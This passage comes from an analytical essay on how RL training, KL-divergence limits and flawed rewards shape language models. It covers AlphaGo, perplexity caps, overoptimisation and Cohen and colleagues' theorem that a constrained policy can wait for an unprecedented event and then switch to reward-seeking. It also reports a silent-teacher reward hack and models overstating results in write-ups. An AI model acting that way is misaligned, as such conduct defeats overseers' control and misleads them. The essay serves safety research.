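Their best evidence comes from a training method that needs much less computation. They took 50 problems that a base model sometimes solved, sampled 20 answers to each, and trained mainly on the tokens where the model had been uncertain. Training made tokens from correct answers more likely and tokens from wrong answers less likely. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 58.6% to 70.6%, between the scores of two versions trained with full reinforcement learning. This strongly suggests that much of the gain on such tests comes from eliciting abilities the base model already had. The method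 still rewards the model's own successes relative to the group average, much like a single round of GRPO, so the result shows how little training the gain requires but not what longer training can achieve.

Counting the changed tokens doesn't show whether an ability is new. Training might change a single token near the start of a long proof. The base model may already have chosen that token once in seven attempts, or only once in a billion, which would put the proof outside its effective support. Training can also change many tokens without adding an ability, as when a model that knows French learns to answer every mathematics problem in French.

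In the addition task, too, success depended on a few critical tokens. A token can be among the model's five most likely and still have a very low probability, and a solution may require many such tokens. For Meng and colleagues' stronger model, the trained model's most likely token had a probability below 1% in the base model at about 5% of the positions where the two models differed substantially. An answer with 280 borrowed tokens might contain about 14 of these. If a solution required all 14, the base model would produce it less than once in 10²⁸ attempts, but it might succeed quite often if other wordings worked just as well.

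Swapping tokens shows which choices improve an answer, but not how often the base model would make equally good choices by itself. A more informative experiment would start with problems the base model fails in thousands of attempts and find the fewest token insertions that lead to a solution. It would then sample the base model at those points to measure how often it finds any continuation that works.

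## Evidence from game players and frontier models

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned from human games, much as a language model first learns from human text. DeepMind then trained successors without human games, starting from random play, and they became stronger than AlphaGo.

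### AlphaGo and a one-in-10,000 move

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. It correctly predicted the human's next move 57% of the time. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself and received a reward for winning. After this reinforcement learning, it beat the original in more than 80% of games. Another network learned from self-play to estimate who would win from a given position.

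During a match, AlphaGo combined its networks with a search through possible continuations. At each point, it explored the move with the highest value of

average result so far + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the probability the policy network gives the move, N is the number of continuations explored from the position, and n is the number of those that began with the move. Results run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. With c at 5, the value in the paper, an untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets a bonus of 0.05 after 10,000 continuations and 0.16 after 100,000. The bonus shrinks as the program tries the move, so the move's results eventually matter more than its initial probability. A KL penalty, by contrast, deducts the same amount for an improbable reply however often that reply has been rewarded.

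AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. *In Two Moves, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol Redefined the Future* (Metz, 2016) reports that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. A program that explores tens of thousands of continuations can easily come across such a move. AlphaGo learned from self-play and search, not from human play, that the move was good. A KL budget of 10 nats per game would have allowed one such move, which requires 9.2 nats, but not two.

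The human prior was still useful. Silver and colleagues found that a network trained to imitate humans guided the search better than the stronger network trained by reinforcement learning. They thought this was because humans consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Similarly, a base language model can overtake its version trained by reinforcement learning when both get many attempts.

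### Learning Go from nothing

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights and was given only the rules. Before each move, it ran 1,600 simulations. The network then learned to predict the winner of the game and the moves that the search preferred. Because the search played better than the network alone, the network always learned from stronger play than its own. Random noise in the move probabilities let the search try moves that the network would have ignored.

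After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. The researchers also trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. This network was stronger at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours.

The imitating network had no reinforcement learning, so that comparison doesn't show that human data harms later reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Master used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, so comparing those two is closer to a fair test. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11. The programs also differed in other ways, including some hand-designed features in Master, so the human start may not explain the result.

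AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues described in 2018, applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi and Go. It won 61% of its Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. It also beat the leading chess program, Stockfish, without training on any human chess games.

Search accounted for much of AlphaGo Zero's playing strength. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, but its network was rated only 3,055 when it chose moves without looking ahead. With a gap of 2,130 points, the weaker player should win about once in 200,000 games. Search also produced the examples the network learned from, so subtracting one rating from the other doesn't remove search's contribution to the network.

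### What games supply

A random Go player still makes legal moves and eventually finishes a game that one side wins, so self-play gives a learning signal from the start. A random language model, however, would almost never write a useful reply. Pretraining makes useful replies common enough for reinforcement learning to find, so AlphaZero's success without pretraining doesn't mean a language model could skip it.

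A computer can also practice by playing millions of games, and the rules determine the winner exactly. Many language tasks have neither advantage. For example, a business plan may take years to test, and the business may fail for reasons unrelated to the plan.

In self-play, the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, so the learner wins about half the time. A beginner who played only against Lee would lose every game and learn almost nothing. The difficulty of an open mathematical problem likewise doesn't adjust to the model's ability.

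Researchers can sometimes build a substitute for graded opponents. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in the formal language Lean, so a program can check them exactly. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated millions of related problems and trained on them before returning to the original. It started from a pretrained network, so it combined AlphaZero's kind of practice with a prior from human text.

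### Proofs that are new to humanity

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version in Lean. A unique game is a puzzle in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. If some solution satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by trying values for one variable and following the links. But in 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from those in which hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

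The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports the comment in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

Although the result is new to humanity, that alone doesn't show whether the ability to find it came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or large-scale search. The Lean proof establishes that the theorem is true, but it includes no record of failed attempts and no comparison with the base model.

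In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the counterexample innovative because it used ideas from a distant area of mathematics. The model seems to have combined existing knowledge in an unusual way, which pretraining on a wide range of mathematics could have made possible. But reinforcement learning could have taught the model to look for such connections, and search could have given it many chances to find one.

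OpenAI disclosed more about ten problems that another internal model solved that summer. One concerned what happens when players play many copies of a quantum game at once. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, recalls spending a couple of years on the subject in graduate school, so specialists had not overlooked it. Willison (2026) reports that the model was an internal version of Astra and that each solution cost less than $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's token prices. OpenAI also published the model's own account of how it arrived at each proof.

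The cost gives a rough limit on how much search went into each solution. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, $2,000 buys 2,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens each. A proof that the model found only once in a million such attempts would cost about $1 million. The solutions were therefore probably within the trained model's effective support, but they may have been far outside the base model's. OpenAI could test this by giving the base model the same problems and token budget, then repeating the test with versions that had different amounts of reinforcement learning.

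As Willison points out, OpenAI did not say how many problems it spent $2,000 each on without finding a solution. If it tried 20 problems, the model solved half of them. If it tried 1,000, the model solved 1%, and the project cost up to $2 million. The proofs are equally correct in both cases, but the two success rates would give very different impressions of how reliably the model can do original mathematics.

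### A training method the models had not seen

The research group Epoch AI set a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated these results in their write-ups. Two newer models already knew of the method and did better, but did not fully solve the task either.

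The newer models' results show why knowing an idea is different from being able to use it. A model may describe a method correctly but still choose poor settings, misread an experiment or give up on a promising version too early. Pretraining can teach a model to describe a method without making it likely to get through the whole sequence of decisions needed to use it.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also found, in two case studies, that agents could carry out research without producing a good result. The agents did all the engineering on questions from two unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected the results. According to the post, agents now make progress on AI research tasks when success is easy to verify.

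This doesn't contradict the mathematical results. A proof follows from axioms, so a model can in principle find it by thinking and checking. A new training method also depends on how real networks behave, which the model has to learn from slow and expensive experiments. Go is closer to mathematics because everything AlphaZero needed to know about good play followed from the rules. The models also differed, as the strongest mathematical results came from internal models, while the first two Epoch AI tested were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

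How the problems were chosen also affects what these results show. OpenAI announced ten successes without saying how many attempts failed, whereas Epoch AI fixed its target in advance and reported how far the models fell short. But Epoch AI's target was also a selected success, because many researchers try to improve training methods and the published method was one that worked. A typical human researcher with the same budget might not have matched it either. The models could not match the best result of a larger human effort on this problem, but one method is too little evidence for a general limit on their originality.

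### A limit based on predicting text

The question of where new abilities come from also affects a proposal for slowing AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the common measure but did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

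overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures, which are logarithms of perplexity, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these figures are in nats per token, GPT-4 gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of 40%, and the later model gave it 47%.

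That small difference compounds over a long text. Over 1,000 tokens, an improvement of 0.15 nats per token makes the actual text about 10⁶⁵ times as probable. OpenAI measured the difference on its own code, not on undiscovered proofs, but better pretraining might similarly make long solutions probable enough to appear in samples. Reinforcement learning could then reward them.

The timing loosely fits this explanation. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The mathematical breakthroughs came during the same period, but reinforcement learning and search methods may also have improved then. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that log-perplexity changed little between GPT-4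 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning models.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly objects to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The table shows figures from Kaplan's essay, as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

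| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on how low a model's loss could go would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Earlier, in Go, a limit on how well a network could predict human moves would have stopped the network that imitated human games before AlphaGo Zero. The imitating network predicted professional moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player.

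Kaplan also argues that companies could easily make their models' loss look worse without making the models less capable. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, but could be brilliant in every other way.

Ivanov also estimated how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, the capability score rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same pattern held at the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The 6.9 points cover all improvements other than perplexity, so they don't measure reinforcement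 learning alone. Companies might also put more effort into those other improvements once a limit applied.

### Where each side thinks ability comes from

Pachocki writes that training a model to predict data produces the intelligence that most other techniques harness. On this view, reinforcement learning mainly uses what the model gained in pretraining. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives a reason to believe this. Each token of pretraining text can provide up to about 16 bits of information, while a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit for a whole attempt, which may run to thousands of tokens.

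But AlphaGo Zero shows that a program can learn a lot from a small amount of reward information. The results of 4.9 million games contain at most 4.9 million bits, or about 0.6 megabytes. The program learned to play far better than any human because it also had the rules and a great deal of computation to work out their consequences. Something similar may be possible in mathematics. A model can probably learn less this way when a task depends on facts about the world, since no amount of practice at checking proofs will reveal an unpublished measurement.

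Kaplan assumes that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable while barely changing its pretraining loss. This assumption can hold even if training creates no new abilities, because the capability score also rises when a model learns to do reliably what it used to do only occasionally. A limit on pretraining loss would miss that increase too, so Kaplan's objection holds even if Pachocki is right that reinforcement learning only harnesses existing abilities.

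The two views lead to different expectations about what happens after a limit takes effect. If reinforcement learning only makes rare successes reliable, gains at a fixed loss should slow once few rare successes remain. If each new skill lets the model find others, the gains could continue much longer. Ivanov fitted a straight line to 18 months of data, which is too little to tell these possibilities apart.

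More search can also replace some reinforcement learning. *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimates that o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and that o1 could make up the difference by using about three times as many tokens. A limit on pretraining loss doesn't restrict the amount of reinforcement learning or the number of tokens a model uses.

Kaplan also worries that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. They might start with a weaker base model and train it much further from its starting point. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay by 凤凰网科技, reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

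## Whether closeness contains a system with a flawed reward

If companies come to rely more on reinforcement learning, flaws in their rewards will matter more. Trying to keep a model close to its base model would limit the damage from those flaws if the base model almost never did anything dangerous, if training succeeded in keeping the new policy close, and if a policy that close couldn't often do what the base model almost never does.

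Training doesn't keep many reasoning models close to their base models. Several of the training runs described earlier had no KL penalty, or one with a weight of only 0.001. With rewards between 0 and 1, that weight barely limits the policy, since the best policy can multiply the base model's odds of one reply against another by up to 10⁴³⁴. The argument can therefore apply only where developers enforce a real limit. Even then, they have to consider what the base model imitates and how well.

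### An imitator is not the people it imitates

A policy can be close to a base model without being close to the people whose writing the model imitates, so a developer who trusts those people can't necessarily trust the policy. Cohen and colleagues show this with a coin example.

Suppose a trusted person always chooses tails, and an imitator has learned to do the same but still chooses heads 1% of the time. The person's divergence from the imitator is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. If a new policy copies the imitator exactly, its divergence from the imitator is zero. But its divergence from the person is infinite, because it sometimes chooses heads and the person never does, so the sum that defines the divergence includes the term 0.01 × ln(0.01/0).

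The same construction works however small the permitted divergence is. For any limit ε up to 1, let the imitator and the new policy both choose heads with probability ε/2. The person diverges from the imitator by −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε, and the new policy doesn't diverge from the imitator at all. The new policy's divergence from the person is still infinite. This is possible because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule for ordinary distances by which two houses that are each within a mile of a church are within two miles of each other.

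The direction in which divergence is measured also matters. Training on human examples reduces people's divergence from the imitator, which ensures that the imitator gives a reasonable probability to the things people do. But it hardly penalises the imitator for giving a little probability to things people never do. A KL penalty then limits the new policy's divergence from the imitator. Neither the training nor the penalty limits the new policy's divergence from people.

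For example, suppose the operators of a chemical plant never switch off a certain alarm, but a model trained on their records gives that action a probability of 1 in 10,000. The operators diverge from the model by only 0.0001 nats, so by the usual standard the model is excellent. A policy that always switches off the alarm diverges from the model by 9.2 nats, which a budget of 10 nats allows.

More records would help in this case. If a simple Bayesian learner starts with no opinion and sees operators leave the alarm on n times in a row, it assigns a probability of 1/(n + 2) to their switching it off next time. After a million such records, making that action certain takes a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the learner's prediction. But the records are much less informative about a situation that no operator has faced.

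### What an unprecedented event permits

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues is about such situations. It assumes an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, which predicts by treating every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what comes next. A program that is L bits long starts with a weight of 2 to the power −L, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. The imitator watches trusted people act and uses Bayes' theorem to shift weight towards the programs that predicted their actions well.

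The proof shows that this imitator can't rule out a sudden change in behaviour:

1. Choose a simple event that has never happened, such as the system's billionth action.
2. Take any program that predicts the trusted people, and add an instruction to pursue the highest reward once that event happens. Suppose the instruction adds Δ bits to the program.
3. The original and altered programs make identical predictions until the event, so no evidence from before it can favour one over the other. The altered program keeps at least 2 to the power −Δ of the original's weight.
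4. This is true of every program. When the event happens, at least that fraction of the imitator's total weight therefore predicts that the people will start maximising reward.
5. A policy that really does start maximising reward is then at most 2 to the power Δ times as likely to produce any sequence of actions as the imitator is. Its divergence from the imitator is at most Δ × ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per bit.

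The theorem as printed gives a looser limit of about 1.44 nats per bit, but the proof supports 0.69. If the extra instruction takes 30 bits, the policy can switch to pursuing reward and continue for all remaining steps while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays within about 21 nats. After a few reward-seeking actions, the imitator assigns higher probability to further ones, so each later one adds little to the total.

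The length of the instruction depends on how hard it is to describe the event, the reward and the target level of reward, plus the length of the planning code. It doesn't depend on how safe the trusted people were. Even if none of them would ever seize control of a computer system, the imitator has data on them only from before the event, so it can't reliably predict what they would do after it.

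The policy can wait for the event before it switches. Until then it copies the imitator exactly, which uses none of the budget. More training data removes some opportunities, because events in the data are no longer unprecedented, but there are always others. A system that has taken 900 million actions can wait for its billionth, and then for its trillionth. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

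### How far the theorem reaches

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and a language model is a finite network that may not resemble it closely. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason to worry about real systems as they become more careful and open-minded. However, the theorem doesn't give the budget at which any particular language model becomes dangerous.

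The danger could also be smaller than the 30-bit example suggests. Code for planning, Bayes' rule and a description of the reward might take 300 bits even in a compact language, and the theorem would then guarantee only that a budget of 208 nats is enough for the switch. A lifetime budget of 20 nats might prevent it. But the theorem gives an upper limit on the divergence needed, so the switch may need less. The theorem's budget also covers the system's whole life, whereas developers usually measure divergence per reply or per token. At 0.01 nats per token, a system uses up 208 nats in about 21,000 tokens.

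The theorem shows that a reward-seeking policy is permitted, but not that training would find it. To conclude that a catastrophe would follow, Cohen and colleagues also assume that the system can interfere with the process that sets its reward, that unsafe strategies like this are the only way to get nearly the maximum reward permanently, and that the system is clever enough to recognise them. These assumptions are plausible for a very capable system acting freely in the world, but not for a small model doing addition, which can earn the maximum reward by adding correctly.

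### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight base model. The model wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and reinforcement learning changed only the teacher. After each of the student's replies, another model rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the teacher's reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

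They first tried the industry's usual fixed penalty per token, but had trouble setting it. A weak penalty stopped mattering once the teacher found a strategy with a high reward, and a stronger one kept the teacher from learning anything. They therefore built a policy network that takes a KL budget for the whole conversation as an input and stays within it. Three training runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had a budget of 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because it reached a much lower reward than the others.

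With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student sent empty replies. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, which is less than a cheerful reply earns, but it uses few tokens. If a pleasant exchange takes 50 tokens and earns 0.95, while a silent one takes 10 tokens and earns 0.5, then over 250 tokens the pleasant teacher earns 4.75 and the silent teacher earns 12.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more silent exchanges. With 10 nats, it couldn't ensure silence every time, but it used nearly all its budget to make silence more likely.

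In both cases, most of the divergence came in the first few replies. After several empty turns, the base model also predicts more empty turns, so continuing the silence adds very little divergence. This matches the theorem, in which a policy diverges once and then follows a pattern the imitator also predicts.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations. It usually preferred the ones with less optimisation behind them.

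| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat teacher | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat teacher | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against 20-nat teacher | 10-nat teacher, 82.3% | 10-nat teacher, 85.7% |

When the researchers doubled the conversation length to 512 tokens and trained the teachers further, empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The same budget now covered twice as many tokens, so the average divergence per token halved, but a larger share of the conversation came after the switch to silence.

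Ten nats is enough to make an event certain if the base model produces it about once in 22,000 attempts, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers repeatedly stay silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" even that often. They conclude that the trained teacher is probably further from real teachers than from the base model's imitation of them. Their conclusion is a guess, because nobody counted silent teachers in Mixtral's training data, which might include blank forms and unfinished scripts.

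The experiment also does not test one step in the theorem, that policies with nearly the maximum reward are simple because "get the most reward" is a short instruction. Silence received a high reward, but it would have been just as simple if it had received none. The experiment does show that a simple, unwelcome habit can take over a conversation under a fairly tight budget.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

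In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had already measured how a flawed reward can go wrong as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights learned from most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked its answers with the gold model.

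The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores closely followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the proxy, and β has nothing to do with the weight of a KL penalty. For best-of-n with α at 1 and β at 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25 nats, and it is back to zero at 25 nats. The formula for best-of-n, which they had chosen using up to 1,000 samples, correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

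Larger proxies and more labels gave better results, but a larger language model reached its best gold score at almost the same divergence as a smaller one. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, so a given number of nats doesn't represent a fixed amount of optimisation. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes increase the divergence without affecting the reward, while a well-targeted change could alter behaviour a great deal within a small divergence budget.

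They also tested a KL penalty. At any divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Stopping early is still useful if a developer knows when to stop, but the penalty didn't steer the policy towards better answers. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, so these methods have the same problem. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested replacing the reference policy with the current policy several times during training. In theory, training in k such stages has the same best policy as training once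 with a penalty k times weaker. The two approaches did reach similar proxy scores, but the true reward was significantly higher with the resets. The true reward can therefore depend on how training reaches a policy, as well as on how far the penalty lets the policy move.

### Errors that are rare and enormous

A flawed reward does the most damage under a KL limit when its largest errors are huge and not too rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. The base model's rewards have a heavy tail if the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t increases. The paper proves that in this case, for any average reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches that reward within that limit.

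The policy almost always behaves like the base model, but occasionally produces an answer with an enormous reward. If it produces answers worth at least t with probability 10/t, those answers add at least 10 to its average reward. The table shows the divergence this requires when the base model's chance of exceeding a reward of t is 1/t³ (a heavy tail) and when it is e^(−t) (a light tail).

| Reward of the rare answers | How often the new policy gives them | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
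|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% of the time | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% of the time | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% of the time | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy in the last row gains 10 points of reward with almost no divergence. If the enormous rewards are errors, the policy's answers are no better than the base model's. The same gain always requires about 10 nats of divergence with the light tail.

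Kwa and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. Suppose the reward's error has a light tail and is independent of an answer's true value, and that true value has no upper limit. Then, as the KL penalty weakens, the true value of the best policy's answers grows without limit. In that case, a developer who keeps the policy close gives up better answers.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large random errors on ordinary ones. The highest scores then go mostly to ordinary answers with large errors in their favor, and beyond some point, selecting for higher scores stops improving quality. Kwa and colleagues think a link between error and true value explains why Gao's gold scores fell even though reward models seem to have light tails.

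The evidence for light tails comes from two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, though scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. A search for strings with unusually high scores found one about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, but the chat model would almost never write it. Using that string for 1% of answers would add about 0.02 to the average reward and 13 nats to the divergence. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so it could have missed a worse error.

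The simplest remedy is to cap the reward, as a right-or-wrong checker does automatically. But a cap can also create errors. If a trading program gets the same reward for any large profit and the same penalty for any large loss, its training discourages losing a billion dollars no more than losing a thousand.

Another remedy is to use a divergence that increases more steeply when the policy multiplies a small probability. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits the gain in reward, even for many heavy-tailed rewards. To test this, they deliberately made the tails heavy by raising a reward model's scores to powers of up to 10, which kept the scores in the same order but made the extremes much larger. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger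 reward model rose and then collapsed. Under the Rényi penalties, it usually rose and levelled off. However, the penalty had the same weight in every run, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of the stability may come from a stronger penalty overall. Zhang, Li and colleagues also say that common reward models look roughly light-tailed.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) recommends the chi-squared divergence. This is the ratio of the new policy's probability for a reply to the reference policy's, averaged over the new policy's replies, minus 1. If a reward model's average squared error on the reference policy's replies is e², its average error on the new policy's replies is at most e × √(1 + chi-squared). Suppose the reward model overrates one in a million of the reference policy's replies by 100 points and makes no other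 errors, so e is 0.1. If a new policy gives such replies 10% of the time, the average error is 10 points. The new policy's KL divergence is only 1.1 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 10,000. Limiting the chi-squared divergence to 10 would keep the average error below 0.34 points.

### What closeness does prevent

KL divergence is still a reasonable choice. Cohen and colleagues compare it with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. If that distance is limited to 1%, a policy can take an action 1% of the time even if the base policy never takes it. They prove that under such a limit, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of trusted people. Under any finite KL divergence, by contrast, an action with zero probability in the base policy stays at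 zero.

When an action is very improbable under the base model but not impossible, the protection depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the base model takes the action once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. A KL budget of 10 nats prevents a policy from taking it reliably but still allows it about 11% of the time. A KL penalty with a bounded reward is much stricter. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, the best policy can multiply the odds of the action by at most about 22,000, so the action stays rarer than once in 10³⁵ attempts. This bound holds whatever flaw the reward has, provided the reward stays within that range and the action is that rare in the base model.

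Staying close to the reference policy can do more if that policy is known to be safe. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use records of a safe policy's behaviour to calculate how far a new policy may depart from it while keeping the risk below a level the user chooses. Their experiments range from answering questions to designing biological molecules. The method avoids the problem with the coin because it compares the new policy with the safe policy rather than with an imitator of it.

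For an open-ended system, such a policy may not exist. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) notes that in fully general environments an agent can't guarantee safety without outside guidance. Cohen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and suggest the more cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which asks for help when unsure.

High reward isn't always a danger sign either. In Go, a higher win rate means better play, and a proof that passes a sound checker is correct however strange it looks. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) find in *Best-of-Tails* that the best way to choose among a model's answers depends on how the reward scores are distributed. For some prompts, a cautious rule misses excellent answers, while for others, picking the top-scoring answer mostly exploits the reward model's errors. A single limit on divergence is the same for both kinds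 of prompt. Their method instead estimates which kind each prompt is, and it did better than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

### Would it help if training only elicits?

Many experiments in earlier sections suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. If it never did anything else, the base model could already do anything dangerous that the trained system could do, at least occasionally.

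That is reassuring only if the base model's abilities are harmless. Text from the web describes fraud, manipulation and computer break-ins, and a model that learns to predict it may learn to do some of these things. Elicitation could then turn an occasional harmful success into a reliable one. The bug in Ziegler's code had this effect on a small scale, since the model could already write explicit text and the reversed reward made it do so all the time. The silent teacher didn't need a new ability either. These examples are mild and don't show how much serious harm current base models could do.

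Ordinary abilities can also be harmful in combination. A model that can write a persuasive email, look up a company's suppliers and fill in a payment form has every skill it needs for invoice fraud, though it may never have combined them. The fraud would do the same harm whether researchers say training elicited the behavior or created it.

Evidence that training only elicits abilities the base model already has would still be useful for testing. Evaluators could sample the base model many times to look for dangerous abilities, and expect training to add no others. But if none of 10,000 attempts succeeds at something harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that handles a million similar requests a day would have 300 harmful successes daily, before any further training. Long tasks are even harder to test, because small gains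 in reliability at each step compound.

How far Cohen's theorem applies in practice also depends on the base model's abilities. The ideal imitator considers every program, including one that plans expertly for reward. A real base model may write "I will now take control of the server" once in a thousand attempts without being able to do it. Making that sentence certain takes only 6.9 nats of divergence, but the model would then try and fail. To succeed, it would need to make a long series of good decisions, and if the base model rarely makes them, each one adds to the divergence. A weak base model and a strict divergence budget together could therefore give real protection, but that protection would shrink as base models became better at planning.

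If training creates new abilities, tests of the base model are less informative about the final system. A strict limit on how far training can move the model from its starting point would still make long, unfamiliar strategies hard to carry out reliably, whether harmful or valuable. Without that limit, developers would have to keep testing the model as it learned.

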